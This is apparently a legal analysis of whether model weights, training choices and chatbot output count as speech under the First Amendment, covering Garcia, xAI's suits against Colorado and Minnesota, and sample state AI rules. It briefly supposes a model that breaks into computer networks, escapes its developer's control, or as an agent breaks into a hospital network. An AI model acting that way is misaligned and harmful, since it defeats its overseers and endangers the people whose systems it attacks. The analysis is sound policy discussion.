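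Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question." A ban on nerve-gas recipes fits that description because it applies regardless of what the person asking thinks about nerve gas. A state could not rely on the opinion, however, because only two justices signed it.

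*Chiles* threatens disclosure laws less than it threatens rules on output. Gorsuch repeated that courts generally review a law less strictly when it requires only factual, noncontroversial information in commercial speech, and he called this a long tradition. He did not say that a law must correct a deception to qualify. Justice Clarence Thomas, a critic of *Zauderer*, joined the opinion. States will quote Gorsuch's remarks on disclosure, although they did not affect the outcome.

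Gorsuch also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a professional's carelessness caused an injury. He reasoned that requiring this proof can leave enough room for protected speech. A law that makes developers pay for injuries caused by careless design might be constitutionally safer than one that penalizes particular answers before anyone has been hurt.

### Whether code is expression

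Around the turn of the century, three appeals courts considered whether code is speech, and all three said that it can be. None said that code always receives the same full protection as a newspaper.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, and federal export rules required him to get a license before posting its source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, 2–1. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The decision is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never ruled.

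In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his course challenged the export rules. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that code also performs functions, which courts should take into account by applying *O'Brien*. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of these decisions for a state. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had targeted what the program could do on a computer, not any idea it conveyed. Federal judges hearing a challenge to a New York law would have to follow that decision.

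Developers would have more trouble showing that model weights are expression than Bernstein had with source code. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in the Colorado case describes weights as a matrix of numerical values that a model learns during training. A programmer can read source code and understand its author's method, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. But researchers do publish weights so others can study them, which gives a developer some basis for comparing weights to a scientific publication. Even if a court accepted the comparison, *Corley* would allow a state to regulate what the weights enable a computer to do.

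### Whether training choices are expression

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives developers a better argument than the code cases do. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in its main feed under its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices just because it wants a different balance of views.

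xAI applies this reasoning to building a model. Its Colorado complaint quotes Kagan's warning about a government that pursues "its own conception of speech nirvana," and points out that someone must decide which sources to include in the training data. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI calls developing a model an "expressive act." The company objects that Colorado would make it change both its training data and its system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

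Some of a developer's choices resemble editorial policy, such as an instruction to avoid political correctness, but others, such as deleting duplicate files or fixing a security flaw, do not. xAI says it built Grok to rely only on evidence and reason, without ideological bias. Colorado could reply that a company that advertises its product's answers as neutral cannot easily claim them as its own message. However, newspapers also promise objectivity and keep their First Amendment rights.

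*Moody* also left states some room to regulate. Kagan said the Court was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a platform might not be expressing anything if it let an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. A large language model's answers may be even further removed from any human decision, since its developer does not see them before the user does.

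### Whether a model's output is speech

The best-known ruling on this question, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), did not settle it. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after using Character Technologies' app, which let people talk to AI characters. She sued for wrongful death and product liability, among other claims. The company asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida to dismiss the case. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

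Conway refused on May 21, 2025. In her order, quoted in midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, she wrote that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that generates a chatbot's text.) But she said only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage," and the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

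She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center. This could help developers a good deal, because a developer could then challenge a limit on a model's answers without proving that the model or the company is speaking. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that not all courts are enthusiastic about a listener's right to receive speech. He also found it odd to discuss that right when the company's own First Amendment role was unclear.

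Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether a model's output is speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway that a model generates text by statistical methods and has no human intent or expressive purpose. It drew a comparison to copyright law, which does not cover works made without a human author. In 2024, the law professor Peter Salib made the related argument that a developer that builds a system able to say almost anything is not communicating any particular thing the system says.

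FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued in a brief that Conway's decision broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also says the decision was wrong. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, with computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson, had argued in 2023 that AI output deserves protection, largely because of the interests of people who read it or use it to write.

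The case for giving AI output some First Amendment protection is strong. Without it, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and most judges would see that as censorship of the people using them. But the interests of readers and writers do not justify protecting everything a model does. For example, no one has a right to receive the code and commands that an AI agent produces when it breaks into a hospital's network.

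A Minnesota case may bring this question to an appeals court. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricts speech based on its content. Minnesota answered that the law is narrowly tailored to stop nonconsensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is not narrowly tailored, although it is critical of both Musk and the apps.

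The trial judge denied an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The decision therefore gives little guidance on whether AI-generated images are speech. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, combined a conduct rule with disclosure duties. Developers of "high-risk" systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. They also had to describe their precautions to the public and report known risks to the attorney general. A system was high-risk if people relied on it for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. Each violation could cost $20,000.

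xAI sued on April 9, 2026, nine days after the Supreme Court decided *Chiles*. It argued that the duty of care would force it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views on race. As evidence, xAI pointed to the law's exemption for diversity programs. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) notes that the company also relied on its users' right to receive information, the theory that Conway accepted in *Garcia*.

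The First Amendment claim was weaker for hiring and lending than xAI suggested. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race is engaging in conduct, whether it uses a manager or a model, and *FAIR* supports treating the words involved as incidental to that conduct. The exemption for diversity programs favored a kind of treatment rather than an opinion. But the definition of a covered use included "any content" that someone relied on for an important decision. Developers of general chatbots cannot easily predict who will rely on the answers, so they might have made their models more cautious on every subject related to race.

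The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause because companies would adjust their systems by demographic group to avoid liability, rather than making a free-speech claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The equal-protection claim also gave the department an automatic right to join, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States enter such cases when the attorney general certifies them as important. The judge let the department in that day on this basis. The department could not use the same route to join a pure compelled-speech challenge to SB 53.

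Three days later, a magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement to pause enforcement. Colorado may not penalize violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The pause also covers any replacement law the legislature passed in the same session.

The legislature replaced the law before it took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the new version drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. CFO Dive adds that it also drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination.

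Colorado moved toward disclosure after a developer challenged its conduct rule. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer to tell its business customers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Companies that use the system must tell consumers that it influenced an important decision and, after an unfavorable one, offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The developer's duties should be fairly easy to defend as regulation of commercial speech because they concern a particular product, the information goes to people using it, and the developer only has to report what it already knows.

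The suit is still open, and the court had not ruled on xAI's constitutional claims by mid-November. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to give businesses at least a year to comply, because the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

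xAI may now have difficulty showing that the law harms it. The new version exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and the developer's terms prohibit that use. xAI could change its terms and marketing to qualify, although its complaint boasts that employers can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting.

### Four sample rules

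The table ranks four possible rules from the least to the most First Amendment risk.

| Rule | Likely review | Risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the model weights | Ordinary review of a conduct rule | Low | Banning developers from publishing weights by choice |
| Test for biological-weapons risk | Ordinary review of a conduct rule | Low, but higher than for security | Requiring a published forecast |
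| Do not release a model above a risk threshold | Intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny if the danger is what the model tells people | Moderate to high | Letting an official refuse permission without clear standards |
| Prevent biased outputs | Strict scrutiny for text; ordinary review for discriminatory decisions | High | Defining bias to favor one side of a political dispute |

A rule requiring developers to secure their model weights would face the least constitutional risk, because locks, passwords and limits on staff access do not communicate anything. The rule would also leave developers free to say what they like and train their models as they choose. If the state also barred developers from publishing their weights, developers could invoke *Bernstein*, and researchers could claim a right to receive the weights.

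**Testing for biological-weapons risk** is also conduct. Testers type questions and read answers, but nearly all laboratory work involves words. Requiring the tests carries extra constitutional risk because the Ninth Circuit, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, objected to making businesses form opinions about harm. A state can reduce that risk by specifying the tests and requiring the developer to keep the scores, without asking it to judge the danger. Officials could then inspect the records instead of requiring a report, within the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

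A law that mandates specific tests requires the state to know which tests are worth running. A disclosure law lets each developer choose its own tests, and legislators can learn from what developers publish. A testing rule written in 2026 might require a developer to keep running a test that had long ago become too easy for its models. The legislature could let an agency update the list of tests, but developers might then challenge the agency's choices one by one.

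Barring the release of models above a threshold would burden speech more than any disclosure rule, if a court considers a model's output speech. The developer could not offer the model at all, and users would lose all its output, most of it harmless. Under *Corley*, the state's best precedent, intermediate scrutiny should apply if a model can break into computer networks or escape its developer's control, because the danger then comes from what the software does.

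A biological threshold is harder to classify, because the model may cause harm by explaining something to a person. Gorsuch discussed a similar problem in *Chiles* when he described *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court treated a ban on expert advice to terrorist groups as a regulation of speech because of the advice's content. The government still won in *Holder*, so a state might satisfy even a demanding test if it had good evidence that a model could help someone cause mass deaths. The state would also have to explain why safeguards or limited access would not be enough.

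The form of the threshold also affects the risk. Developers can tell whether a model meets a threshold set as a score on a named test. California's vetoed 2024 bill would have barred release if a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which is much easier to attack as vague. Requiring official approval of each model would be riskier still, because it would resemble the export licenses in *Bernstein*. A legislature worried only about the First Amendment would probably be safer requiring developers to publish their test scores than prohibiting release.

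A rule against biased outputs carries the most constitutional risk because the state must decide which answers are biased. If the state penalized a chatbot for describing immigration too favorably or too critically, it would be taking a side, and both *Moody* and *Chiles* would count heavily against it. A politically neutral definition of bias would help, but someone would still have to apply it to particular sentences. The state would have a much better chance of defending a rule that regulates decisions instead of text, such as one prohibiting employers from using a model that rejects qualified applicants because of their race.

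Conduct rules also carry legal risks outside the First Amendment, including federal preemption, vagueness and claims under the Commerce Clause that a state is regulating business in other states.
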